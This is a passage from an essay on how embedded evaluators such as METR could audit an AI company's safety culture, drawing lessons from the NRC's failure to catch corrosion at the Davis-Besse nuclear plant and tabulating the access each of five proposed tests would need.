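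The corrosion had been developing for years and had left signs. Rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and boric acid built up on the air coolers. A photograph from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. *Nuclear Regulation* (US Government Accountability Office, 2004) concluded that the NRC should have discovered the problem but had inaccurate and incomplete information about conditions at the plant. Inspectors knew about some of the symptoms but did not recognise what they meant. The NRC also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

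The NRC had other warnings besides the inspectors'. In late 2001 its staff, worried about cracks at similar plants, considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year, but let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the plant's owner had influenced this decision. The plant's operator eventually accepted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay.

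So legal authority, permanent presence and rotation did not make up for the inspectors' lack of the right expertise or for an operator who misled them. Anthropic's reputation for caution could make an odd result seem less urgent to its evaluators, as Davis-Besse's reputation did for the NRC. METR's six employees also face a harder technical problem than the NRC's inspectors did, because engineers in 2002 already understood how boric acid corrodes steel.

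Hindsight bias applies here too, and nobody can count the accidents that resident inspectors have prevented at other plants. Davis-Besse is more useful as a guide to what inspectors need to ask for. A resident inspector who had seen the clogged filters, the coolers and the photograph together, and who knew about the cracks elsewhere, would have had good reason to demand a look under the deposits.

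### Running the five tests from inside

An embedded evaluator could try all five tests in some form. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the more promising place to start because it gives broader access, but METR's published work so far includes none of the tests.

| Situation | What an evaluator with an employee's access could examine | What else she would need |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is silent | Internal messages about worrying results that no threshold covers | Permission to plant a false result |
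| Compliance is expensive | Schedules and engineers' requests for more time | Sales forecasts and records of executives' and directors' meetings |
| Nobody is watching | Old logs, compared with logs from after her arrival | A guarantee that the company has kept the logs intact |
| The rule can be relaxed | Exemptions and repeated tests before and after a change of policy | Earlier drafts and the reasons for the change |
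| Someone brings bad news | What happened to each concern that staff raised | Personnel files, former employees and protection for her sources |

The easiest question to investigate is probably whether staff become less strict when the company loosens a rule. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, before METR's staff arrived, so nobody could have changed their behaviour to suit the evaluators. METR could count how many customers received exemptions from the weapons classifiers in the six months before the change and the six months after. A rise would need an explanation, which might be innocent if the classifiers had been blocking a lot of harmless research.

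To judge whether staff look for dangers that no rule covers, an evaluator would have to read what engineers wrote to each other at the time. If someone noticed a model behaving strangely in a way that no threshold covered, and her colleagues spent two days on it before anyone senior heard about it, that would be good evidence of internalised caution. The evaluator would also have to look for cases that people ignored, which leave much less written evidence.

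Her presence spoils any test of how people behave when unwatched, as the auditors' presence did in hospitals. Logs from before October 2026 avoid this problem if the company recorded enough detail. Staff may also get used to having six observers in the office after a few months. The behavior observed then would be more natural, and the early observations would provide a useful comparison.

To judge what a company will sacrifice for safety, an evaluator has to know how much its leaders believed a delay would cost. Ordinary employees usually can't see sales forecasts or board minutes, so access "like an employee's" may not include the most important evidence. The same limit applies to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1. An assessor whose agreement covered only the model's behaviour could establish how badly it had done in tests, but not whether anyone had expected it to make money.

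Assessing how a company treats bad news requires the most additional access. An evaluator could trace every safety concern raised in one year to a decision, then check whether the people who raised them received worse reviews or left sooner than similar colleagues. That would require confidential personnel files. The evaluator would also want to interview former employees, including those who had no complaint, to reduce the selection bias that comes from relying on public resignations.

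Much of this work depends on employees willing to explain what the records mean, as Korbak did for METR. After his dismissal, some employees may answer only what they are asked. METR dealt with OpenAI's staff before and after October 2026, so it could compare how quickly they replied, how much information they volunteered and how often a lawyer joined the call.
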